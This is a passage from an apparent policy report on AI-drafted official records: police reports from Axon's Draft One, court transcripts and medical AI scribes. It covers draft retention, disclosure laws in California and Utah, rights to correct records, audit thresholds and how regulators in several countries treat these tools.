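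Some departments could not tell which reports AI had drafted. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list theirs. Lafayette was one of two departments that had deliberately turned off Draft One's disclosure defaults, according to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the end of each AI-drafted report, and found more than 3,000 reports from a four-month period by searching for it. Axon kept its own list of which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to find its AI-drafted reports.

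Axon argued in its defence that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft, only the final report. EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's account, while Axon's software generates Draft One's text and the officer then edits it. EFF has the better argument, because an AI draft, unlike an officer's own draft, can show that an accusation was in the report before the officer typed anything.

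According to Axon's May 2026 guide, a department can now keep Draft One's original drafts and produce a list of every use of the tool. Draft retention is available only in the United States and is off by default. It saves the AI's version but none of the officer's later edits.

EFF supported keeping drafts because judges and defence lawyers could then see which parts of a report the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. Draft One's notes feature undermines that comparison, because the program works the officer's notes into the draft without storing them. A department that wants to preserve the comparison should have officers add their observations after the draft appears.

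Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign the acknowledgement. The log still records their request for the draft, so an auditor should search for requests instead of signatures.

### California's disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, which codifies it, requires departments to have a policy on AI-drafted reports. Each report must name every AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The code lets a department put the notice on every page or in the body of the report, although Putman, in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI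 report writing*, described it as compulsory on every page.

The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. An earlier version of the bill would have required departments to keep every draft and every change. The final law is easier to follow and loses little, because comparing the first draft with the signed report still shows what changed overall.

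Under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement. If the draft describes a man as "calm" and the signed report describes him as "aggressive", a defence lawyer probably can't argue that the officer contradicted an earlier statement, but can still ask why the officer changed the word.

Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association welcomed the law in a state Senate press release, arguing that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Police chiefs objected to the administrative burden, as did the Peace Officers Research Association of California, although its president said amendments had improved the bill.

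The law requires departments to identify the footage but not to keep it. California's separate guidelines on body cameras recommend keeping routine footage for at least 60 days and footage of an arrest for at least two years. A department could therefore have the report, the first draft and a log entry for a recording it has deleted.

The section also requires the department to keep the first draft, but it doesn't require anyone to give the draft to the defence, so a defence lawyer has to know to ask for it. Its definition of AI covers programs that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. The definition may not cover an officer giving ChatGPT a sentence and some pictures, as the immigration agent in Illinois did. The section sets no penalty and gives courts no instructions on how to treat a report that lacks the notice.

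There is little evidence of compliance. Putman reports that before the law took effect, police in Fresno said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails and needed only a minor change to put the notice on every page. That is the department's description of its own plans. A better test would be to pick 50 AI-drafted reports at random and ask the department for the first draft of each.

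A California department that leaves Draft One on its default setting would fail this test, because the program would keep no drafts. Another setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the footage they were based on, and Axon warns departments against using this setting if they keep reports for longer than footage. Draft One also deletes the whole first draft when a department blacks out a narrative under a partial sealing order, so the department has to save a copy beforehand.

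### Utah's law and the limits of a notice

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer in any police report or other law enforcement record written partly or wholly with generative AI. The record's author must also certify that they have read the record and reviewed it for accuracy. The law covers more records than California's and more programs, including ChatGPT. But it does not require departments to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a defendant may learn that AI was used to write a report and have no way to find out which text it generated.

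The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made police departments publish which safeguards they used, including planted errors. Residents of Heber City could then have learned that their police had left the planted errors turned off. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it came back from the House in March without becoming law, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). The bill would still have let prosecutors use evidence from a department that broke the rules.

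In the Arizona drink-driving case described earlier, the trooper's statement included reported observations such as the car leaving its lane and the smell of alcohol. It ended with a disclosure that an AI tool, Truleo, had assisted, and that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account". Henderson reports that Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner who heard the case, was still "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations.

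A lawyer for the state police told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and that a supervisor must review it. The disclosure mentioned neither step. If the trooper had attached the first draft and a note of what they had checked, Fenzel could have weighed both. The suspect missed his next court date, according to Henderson, so a vague disclosure can harm the prosecution as well as the defence.

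### The case for deleting

Keeping everything also puts people's privacy at risk. A clinic that stores every recording holds thousands of hours of patients describing their illnesses, relationships and drug use. A thief could copy the files, and a lawyer in a custody dispute could ask a court for them. Some patients would refuse to let the doctor use a scribe if they knew the audio would last for years.

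The law firm Clifford Chance gives company boards similar advice. Its *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) recommends that a board approve its minutes at the next meeting and then delete the AI recordings, transcripts and summaries of the meeting they cover. British companies must keep minutes for at least ten years, and a transcript that isn't deleted might count as a record that the company has to keep as well. A summary that wrongly records a decision to cut jobs could trigger a duty to consult staff while the board is still considering its options. The firm makes exceptions for litigation, investigations, freedom of information requests and people's requests for their own data.

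This works reasonably well for a board, because the directors were at the meeting and can correct the minutes before anyone deletes the recording. Patients and suspects rarely get that chance. The exception for litigation doesn't help them much, since nobody expects a lawsuit over an unnoticed error. If a clinic deletes its audio after a week, a patient who first reads the note three months later, when an insurer refuses a claim, will have nothing to check it against.

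A clinic could instead keep the audio for 90 days from the day the patient can first read the note, or longer if the patient disputes something, and log every time someone opens the recording. Keeping only the AI transcript wouldn't be enough, since it repeats anything the software misheard.

Courts have a stronger reason to keep audio, as the Law Society has urged, because an appeal may come years after the trial. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, asked in New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) how courts would safeguard recordings of hearings that exclude the public. A court can address both concerns by keeping the audio and restricting who may hear it.

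### When the public can ask for drafts and prompts

Public bodies have less freedom than companies to delete records. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (Coates' Canons, 2026) says that in North Carolina, the prompts officials give an AI tool for public business, and its output, are public records unless an exception applies. Exceptions cover criminal investigations and social services, so the rule matters most for meetings. If a county manager turns on transcription in a video call about a department's budget, the public may be able to request the transcript, including any errors.

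Public records law still applies when someone uses a personal ChatGPT account to make a record. It probably also applies to records stored on a supplier's computers, if the government has a right to retrieve them. In 2023, a state appeal court rejected the city of Charlotte's argument that survey answers held by its contractor were not public records.

The state lets officials destroy many drafts once they have approved the final version, provided the drafts are "no longer necessary to support the analysis or conclusions of the official record". This rule is close to Clifford Chance's advice, except that under it a resident who asks in time may get the draft. When someone disputes the minutes, the clerk should treat the draft and the recording as still necessary.

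Prompts can reveal instructions that aren't apparent from the finished document. In Washington state, a city employee asked ChatGPT to write contract requirements that would "exclude" a particular supplier "without explicitly saying so", and a rival won the $2.7 million contract. A reporter found out by requesting the chat log. Similarly, if a clerk told an AI system to play down a councillor's objection, the minutes might read naturally, and only the prompt would show what the clerk had done.

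### Who can contest which record

| Challenger | Right | Deadline | Who decides | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in the United States | Ask for an amendment under federal privacy rules (45 CFR 164.526) | Provider must act within 60 days, or 90 with written reasons | The provider | Provider links a correction to the entry |
| Patient in the EU or UK | Have inaccurate personal data corrected (GDPR, Article 16) | One month, or three for complex requests | The organisation, then a regulator or court | Organisation corrects or completes the data |
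| Defendant in the United States | Disclosure of evidence and cross-examination | Varies; in California, disclosure at least 30 days before trial | Trial judge, and the jury if there is one | Court excludes or doubts the evidence, but the report stays as it is |
| Appellant in a US federal court | Correction under Appellate Rule 10(e) | None in the rule itself | Usually the trial court | Court corrects the transcript for the appeal |
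| Member of a meeting | Propose a change to the minutes | Usually the next meeting | The members, by vote | Members approve corrected minutes |
| Absent member of the public | Inspect the minutes and request other records | Before the institution destroys them | Nobody has to rule on a correction | None, unless the institution agrees or a court steps in |

American patients have only a limited right to correct their notes, because the provider that wrote the note decides whether it is wrong. It can refuse if it considers the note "accurate and complete". The patient can then add a statement of disagreement, which the provider must link to the disputed entry, and can complain to the federal health department. If the provider accepts the correction, it must make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names, and anyone it knows has relied or may rely on the wrong version to the patient's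 harm. This gives some protection against copied errors, but only if the provider knows who has copies.

The European right to have personal data corrected covers anyone the data describes, not only the patient. The organisation must normally tell everyone who received the wrong version about the correction. The right works best for factual errors. If the note clearly presents a diagnosis as the doctor's opinion, the patient may be able to add their disagreement to the record but not have the opinion removed.

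American defendants have their strongest protection at trial, where hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court. The federal rules generally stop prosecutors from using a police report as evidence of what an officer saw, so the officer has to testify and face questions. Those rules don't apply to bail decisions, sentencing or probation revocations. Most cases also end in guilty pleas, so few defendants get to question the officer at a trial. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a plea deal, the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose material that undermines a witness. That material could include a first draft of the report that casts doubt on the officer's account.

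Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, would probably not change this. It would apply the reliability test for expert evidence to machine output that a party offers without an expert. An officer's account of a stop is not expert evidence, and if the officer testifies, the court has a witness. The rule would be more likely to matter if a prosecutor offered an AI system's own analysis of a recording. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

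Appellants have a clearer way to correct the record under Rule 10(e). The trial court settles any dispute over whether the record shows what really happened there, and the parties can also agree on a correction. Nobody can use the rule to add evidence that the trial court never heard. The judge can settle most disputes by listening to a recording, but may have to rely on notes and memory if there isn't one.

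The government has yet to explain how courts in England and Wales would handle errors in AI transcripts. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked how it would identify, challenge and correct them in criminal cases. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, replied in *Criminal Proceedings* (2026) that any wider use of AI transcripts would come with "robust processes" for all three, but she did not describe them. She also cited "strong accuracy" in tests in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, without giving an error rate. The lack of detail is understandable during a pilot, but an appellant will need to know whom to ask, by when, and whether the audio still exists.

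### One disputed sentence, two routes

The driver in the invented case first sees "He said he fell asleep at the wheel" in his medical note and asks the hospital to amend it. The hospital's scribe deleted the audio after a week, so the hospital asks the doctor, who doesn't remember the exact words and rereads the note. After 50 days, the hospital refuses because it considers the note accurate. The driver adds a statement that he said the opposite. A life insurer later reads both and has to guess which is true.

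A prosecutor reads the police report and charges a driver with reckless driving. The driver's lawyer asks for the body-camera footage, the first draft and the audit trail. On the footage, the driver says "didn't", which makes a sentence in the report false. The first draft already contains that sentence, and the audit trail shows that the officer added no notes, so the software probably misheard the driver and the officer missed the error. The prosecutor drops the charge.

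The police department still holds the signed report with the false sentence in it, and California's AI law doesn't require a correction. The lawyer can ask the officer to file a supplementary report, but an insurer that has a copy of the original may never see the supplementary one. The driver had a formal right to ask the hospital for a correction, but he had no recording to support his request. He should send the hospital the police footage with a second request, which would be much harder to refuse.

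### Who has the least power

The driver could at least contest the records as a patient and a defendant. Someone the police describe in a report but never charge has no trial at which to see the evidence or question the officer. In the United States, a witness whose statement is recorded incorrectly in a police report can usually get it corrected only if the department chooses to do so.

The American right to amend a medical note belongs to the patient, so other people in the note can't use it. In the earlier example, Daniel Hale's mother told a doctor she thought Daniel had grabbed her wrist. If the note had dropped "she thinks", Daniel could not have demanded a correction, even though his mother's suspicion would have been recorded as fact. European law would let him request one. A child in care may have the same right but be too young to know the record exists.

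An institution can go beyond what the law requires and let anyone described in a record submit a short correction. Someone other than the person who signed the record can then check the correction against the recording and reply by a fixed date. If the reviewer finds an error, the institution should fix the record and send the corrected version to everyone who received the original. If the recording no longer exists, the reviewer should say so in the file instead of declaring the record accurate.

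## Deciding where AI may write the record and overseeing it

An institution that keeps finding the same error in different people's records may need to change the system as well as correct the records. It can forbid AI drafting, use AI only for a transcript or an index, allow drafts that a person reviews, or require staff to use AI. It will probably need different policies for different records.

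### The case for each policy

The best argument for a ban is that reviewers miss too many errors. A ban also keeps the signatory's memory separate from the software's text and spares the institution the cost of testing. *SF 4575* (2026), a bill in the Minnesota Legislature, would stop government bodies from using AI to create or draft official records. It exempts dictation, so an officer could still dictate a report but could not have software write one from the footage. Anyone could sue to enforce the ban after giving 90 days' notice. However, staff might turn to public chatbots, and violations would be hard to spot because even supervisors can't reliably recognise AI-assisted reports.

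If AI produces only a transcript or an index, a person still decides what matters. A social worker could search the transcript for "school", listen to that part of the recording and write the note herself. Ireland's courts plan to use AI text in much this way. The social worker would save less time than if AI drafted the whole note, and her manager would have to make sure busy staff didn't paste the transcript into the file instead of writing a note.

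A reviewed draft can save more time and include details the signatory forgot, such as the car's colour in the Oklahoma City report. If the institution keeps the recording and the first draft, it can also measure how often the software and the reviewers make mistakes. This policy works only if reviewers have time to check each draft.

The main reason to require AI is consistency. If every court in a state uses the same tested tool, the state can audit them all in the same way, and no appellant lacks a transcript because the local court had no stenographer. Kerala requires its trial courts to use AI to record witness evidence. Any such rule needs exceptions. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration says that patients can refuse an AI scribe, and that the health professional should then offer to record the visit another way.

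### The comparison with human records

Supporters of AI drafting argue that critics should compare it with the records people actually write, not with a perfect record. Doctors leave things out of notes, court reporters mishear some dialects and officers reshape what suspects tell them. If an AI-assisted record would be better than the one staff would otherwise write, refusing to use AI also does harm.

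Error rates in AI-written records should be compared with those in records people write unaided, but few institutions have done this. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says scribes reduce errors in data entry but gives no figures. The Federation of American Scientists cites no error rate for reports that police officers write unaided.

A fair test would review signed human-written and AI-assisted records by the same standard and count serious errors separately. Suppose 1,000 human-written notes contain 200 omissions and 10 unsupported statements, while 1,000 AI-assisted notes contain 100 omissions and 40 unsupported statements. The AI-assisted notes have a third fewer errors in total. But if 17% of omissions and 44% of unsupported statements are serious, as in the Tortus study, the human-written notes have about 38 serious errors and the AI-assisted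 notes about 35.

The comparison should also cover how far errors spread, since a faulty template affects every clinic that uses it.

### Which facts should change the choice

| Fact | AI drafting is safer if | AI drafting is riskier if |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Someone can easily reverse a decision based on the record | The record could cost someone their liberty, their child or urgent treatment |
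| Recording | It survives until the person described has had time to read the record | The system deletes it once someone signs the draft |
| Chance to object | The person described sees the record before anyone acts on it | That person may never learn that the record exists |
| First-hand knowledge | The signatory was present and signs the same day | The signatory was absent or signs weeks later |

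The person who signs an AI-drafted record can check it against a recording or their own memory of the event. A transcriber who missed the hearing can still check every word if the audio is good, and a doctor whose AI scribe deletes the audio can correct some errors from memory. If the signatory was absent and no recording survives, nobody can check the draft, so the institution should not allow AI to write the record.

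A court without a stenographer may have no other way to produce a transcript, so banning AI isn't always the better choice, even when the stakes are high. An arrest report is different because the officer was there and can write an account without AI. The suspect usually can't object to the report before the prosecutor reads it. A police department could have officers write their own accounts first, then use an AI transcript to check what people said.

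### Overseeing the system

Oversight starts with a pilot. NHS England allows pilots of AI scribes to last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet its requirements during them. The institution should randomly assign some interactions to AI drafting and the rest to current practice, record all of them, and audit the signed records. It should set its limits before it sees the results, so that a manager who favours AI drafting can't relax them afterwards.

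The limits below are examples for an invented clinic that signs 20,000 AI-assisted notes a year. During the pilot, it audits 300 AI-assisted notes and 300 ordinary notes. After the pilot, it audits 50 AI-assisted notes a month.

| Error in the signed note | Most allowed in 300 pilot notes | Number in a monthly sample that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented drug, dose or allergy | 0 | 1 |
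| Examination, consent or warning that never happened | 0 | 1 |
| Omission that could change treatment | 9 (3%) | 4 |
| Misattribution or lost doubt that could change treatment | 6 (2%) | 3 |
| Unfair wording | 15 (5%) | 6 |
| Spelling mistake or text under the wrong heading | No limit | No trigger, but the clinic counts them |

If the clinic finds a wrong drug in a note, it stops using the template that produced the error, asks the supplier for the cause and tests the corrected version on new notes. Even if it finds no wrong drugs in 300 notes, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 200 notes a year, so the clinic also uses software to compare the drugs in every note with those in its prescribing system.

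When a month's check reaches the trigger of four serious omissions, the clinic checks another 100 notes before it blames the scribe, because the result could be due to chance. If 3% of notes have a serious omission, about one month in 16 will reach the trigger. If the rate rises to 10%, about three-quarters of months will.

Checking doctors' own notes shows whether the limits are realistic. If those notes have serious omissions in 8% of visits, an AI scribe that has them in 4% would fail the 3% limit but still be an improvement. The clinic could then raise the limit, provided it wrote down why.

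Once the scribe is in regular use, NHS England wants organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's.

The clinic should also retest the scribe after each model update. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to secure the right to audit compliance throughout the contract, including when the AI model changes. With patients' permission, the clinic could keep 100 recordings, each with a checked list of facts, and run them through the old and new versions. Its contract should let it delay an update that fails this test.

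Complaints reveal few errors because most people never compare a record with its source. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, recommends logging substantive corrections as "near misses". Otherwise, Hopkins warns, careful staff may "quietly prop up a weak system" without managers noticing. If doctors correct 30 doses in a month and no patient complains, a clinic that counts only complaints could think its AI scribe is safe when the corrections suggest it is dangerous. The clinic still needs its monthly audit to interpret a fall in corrections.

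Staff also need somewhere to report errors that get through. In England they can use local incident systems, which feed into a national patient safety service. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, but that duty doesn't cover an AI scribe that isn't a medical device. The contract should therefore require the supplier to tell the clinic about serious errors at other customers.

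Finally, the clinic needs a rule for when to suspend all AI drafting. It might do so if an error harms a patient, if a dangerous error returns after the supplier's fix, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the time savings should have the power to apply the rule. After a suspension, staff would search the notes signed since the last clean audit for the same fault. The clinic can suspend AI drafting only if doctors still have time to write notes themselves, so it shouldn't fill every minute saved with extra appointments.

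### Police departments that are too small to test

A police department could follow the same steps, using the footage as the source. But about three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and few agencies that small could audit 600 reports.

In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, which the federation's memo describes, error rates varied between products and between types of report, so it isn't safe to assume that all products are alike. One draft stated that an assault victim had refused to go to hospital, although the information given to the AI didn't include why the victim hadn't gone. In another experiment, experienced officers corrected prepared reports and missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers hadn't been trained to edit AI text,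 and the memo gives no error rates.

The federation wants the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, to develop a test, apply it to every product and major update, and share the results with all agencies. The federation also wants research on training officers to edit drafts and on planting the kinds of errors AI makes. Each agency would then write its own plan to ban public chatbots, introduce AI in stages and require each report to state what the AI did and what information it used.

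Central testing would save thousands of departments from repeating the same work, but it can't measure how carefully one department's officers review their drafts. A small department can check that itself. If 5% of its signed reports contain a serious error, comparing five random reports a month with the footage gives it about a 95% chance of finding at least one within a year. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried monthly audits against footage.

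The federation suggests starting with reports where errors matter less, such as traffic incidents. If Ferguson is right that errors in minor cases are rarely discovered, the department should audit those reports from the start. It should also count errors that wouldn't affect the charge. Prosecutors in King County described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Defence lawyers could raise that mistake whenever the officer who signed the report testifies.

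Until a national programme exists, neighbouring departments could share the cost of one test. A department that can't join a test or audit its own reports shouldn't let AI draft them.

### Proposed rules for court transcripts

In March 2026, members of both major U.S. parties introduced matching bills, H.R. 7997 and S. 4154, on speech-to-text software in courts. The *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Attorney General to set up a 15-member task force through the National Institute of Justice. The task force would have 18 months to report on accuracy, costs, security and other risks. It would also consider whether transcripts should carry a label and data showing which software version made them and what it changed. Version data would be particularly useful because a court that discovered a faulty version could find every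 transcript it had affected.

Eleven of the task force's members would come from outside the federal government, and none of them could work for or receive money from an AI company. One would come from a professional association that specialises in court records. FedScoop reports that the National Court Reporters Association backs the legislation. The association's members also have an interest in the findings, so the task force should publish its method.

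Neither bill would restrict AI transcription while the task force worked. The U.S. Senate's bill of the same name (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee on 19 March, and PolicyRisk's page still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

The Minnesota Legislature's proposed *SF 5303* (2026) would go further and bar AI output from being the sole basis for an official court record. A qualified court reporter would have to check and certify the record and name the AI tool used, and the court would have to document how the reporter checked the record. If the AI's version differed from the human-verified one, the human-verified version would be official.

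Letting the reporter's certified transcript prevail is sensible when the reporter has corrected a misheard word. But the rule covers any conflict with an "artificial intelligence-generated output, transcript, or recording". If a judge read "recording" to include ordinary audio of the hearing, a reporter's mistake could prevail over the best evidence of that mistake. The bill should state that parties can use the audio to correct a certified transcript.

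SF 5303 also defines a qualified court reporter as a stenographer. An earlier draft, the Minnesota Legislature's *A bill for an act relating to official court reporters*, left that term undefined and included transcribers in its definition of human oversight. The newer wording would make AI hardest to use in courts without a stenographer, which need it most. The House version, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5155* (2026), went to a committee on 16 May and had not advanced by June. Supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal for the next legislature to consider it.

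### How health regulators treat AI scribes

| What the scribe does | Britain | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit | Not a medical device | Not a medical device | Probably administrative support, which is not a device |
| Drafts a letter using the patient's record | Not a device if it adds no new clinical information | Not a device if it also leaves the choice of relevant history to the clinician | Position unclear |
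| Suggests a diagnosis nobody stated | Device | Device, although some need not be registered | Often escapes device rules if the doctor can review the basis for it |

Britain's rules depend heavily on what the manufacturer says a product is for. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, only one of which counts as a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because of their marketing. Suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device to join the NHS's list. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry group techUK welcomed the new guidance for its clarity.

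The college is right that an AI scribe makes the same errors however it is advertised. But the old rule offered limited protection, because only medical devices in Class IIa or above must have outside certification.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed 12 widely used AI scribes and found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. If an update turns a scribe into a medical device, the supplier must register it, qualify for an exemption or remove the new function. A TGA official said enforcement could follow within 12 months, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*.

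In the United States, a 2016 law excludes software for administrative support and electronic patient records from the definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has indicated that software for "facilitating clinical documentation" counts as administrative support, but how it views the full range of documentation tools is unclear, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

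The FDA is more permissive about diagnoses than its British and Australian counterparts. In a public briefing on its January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said they don't intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that analyses the scan itself would still face those rules. The position may change, since the agency asked for comments in August on how to regulate generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

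None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for an ordinary scribe, so the buyer has to set one.

### Who should pay for errors

Current rules place much of the responsibility on the person who signs the record. Australian clinicians must verify what goes into a patient's record, and NHS staff remain responsible for checking AI text before anyone relies on it. British social workers are legally accountable for their records even when AI drafts them, according to Government Transformation. This gives the people who sign a reason to check, but a doctor can't change the supplier's software or reduce the number of patients booked that day.

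The institution chooses the tool, sets the workload and benefits from the time saved. Hopkins argues that it is also responsible for the risk, and that front-line staff should not have to "absorb institutional risk personally". NHS England says NHS organisations may have a duty of care that they can't pass to anyone else. A hospital could therefore have to compensate a patient even if an AI scribe caused the error, and then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England calls this area of law "largely uncharted".

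Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of these devices. The providers argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. But a rule for devices wouldn't cover AI scribes that fall outside the definition of a device, and suppliers can fairly reply that they don't control whether a doctor reads the draft.

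The institution should compensate the injured person first, so that a patient doesn't have to prove whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was at fault. It should then recover the cost from the supplier if the product caused the error, as when a template adds false statements of consent. Doctors should face discipline for signing notes unread, but not for missing one plausible error because the hospital allows a minute per note.

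Buyers should settle these terms in the contract before anyone uses the tool. A small clinic has little power to negotiate them, so national and regional purchasers should require suppliers to accept them before joining an approved supplier list.
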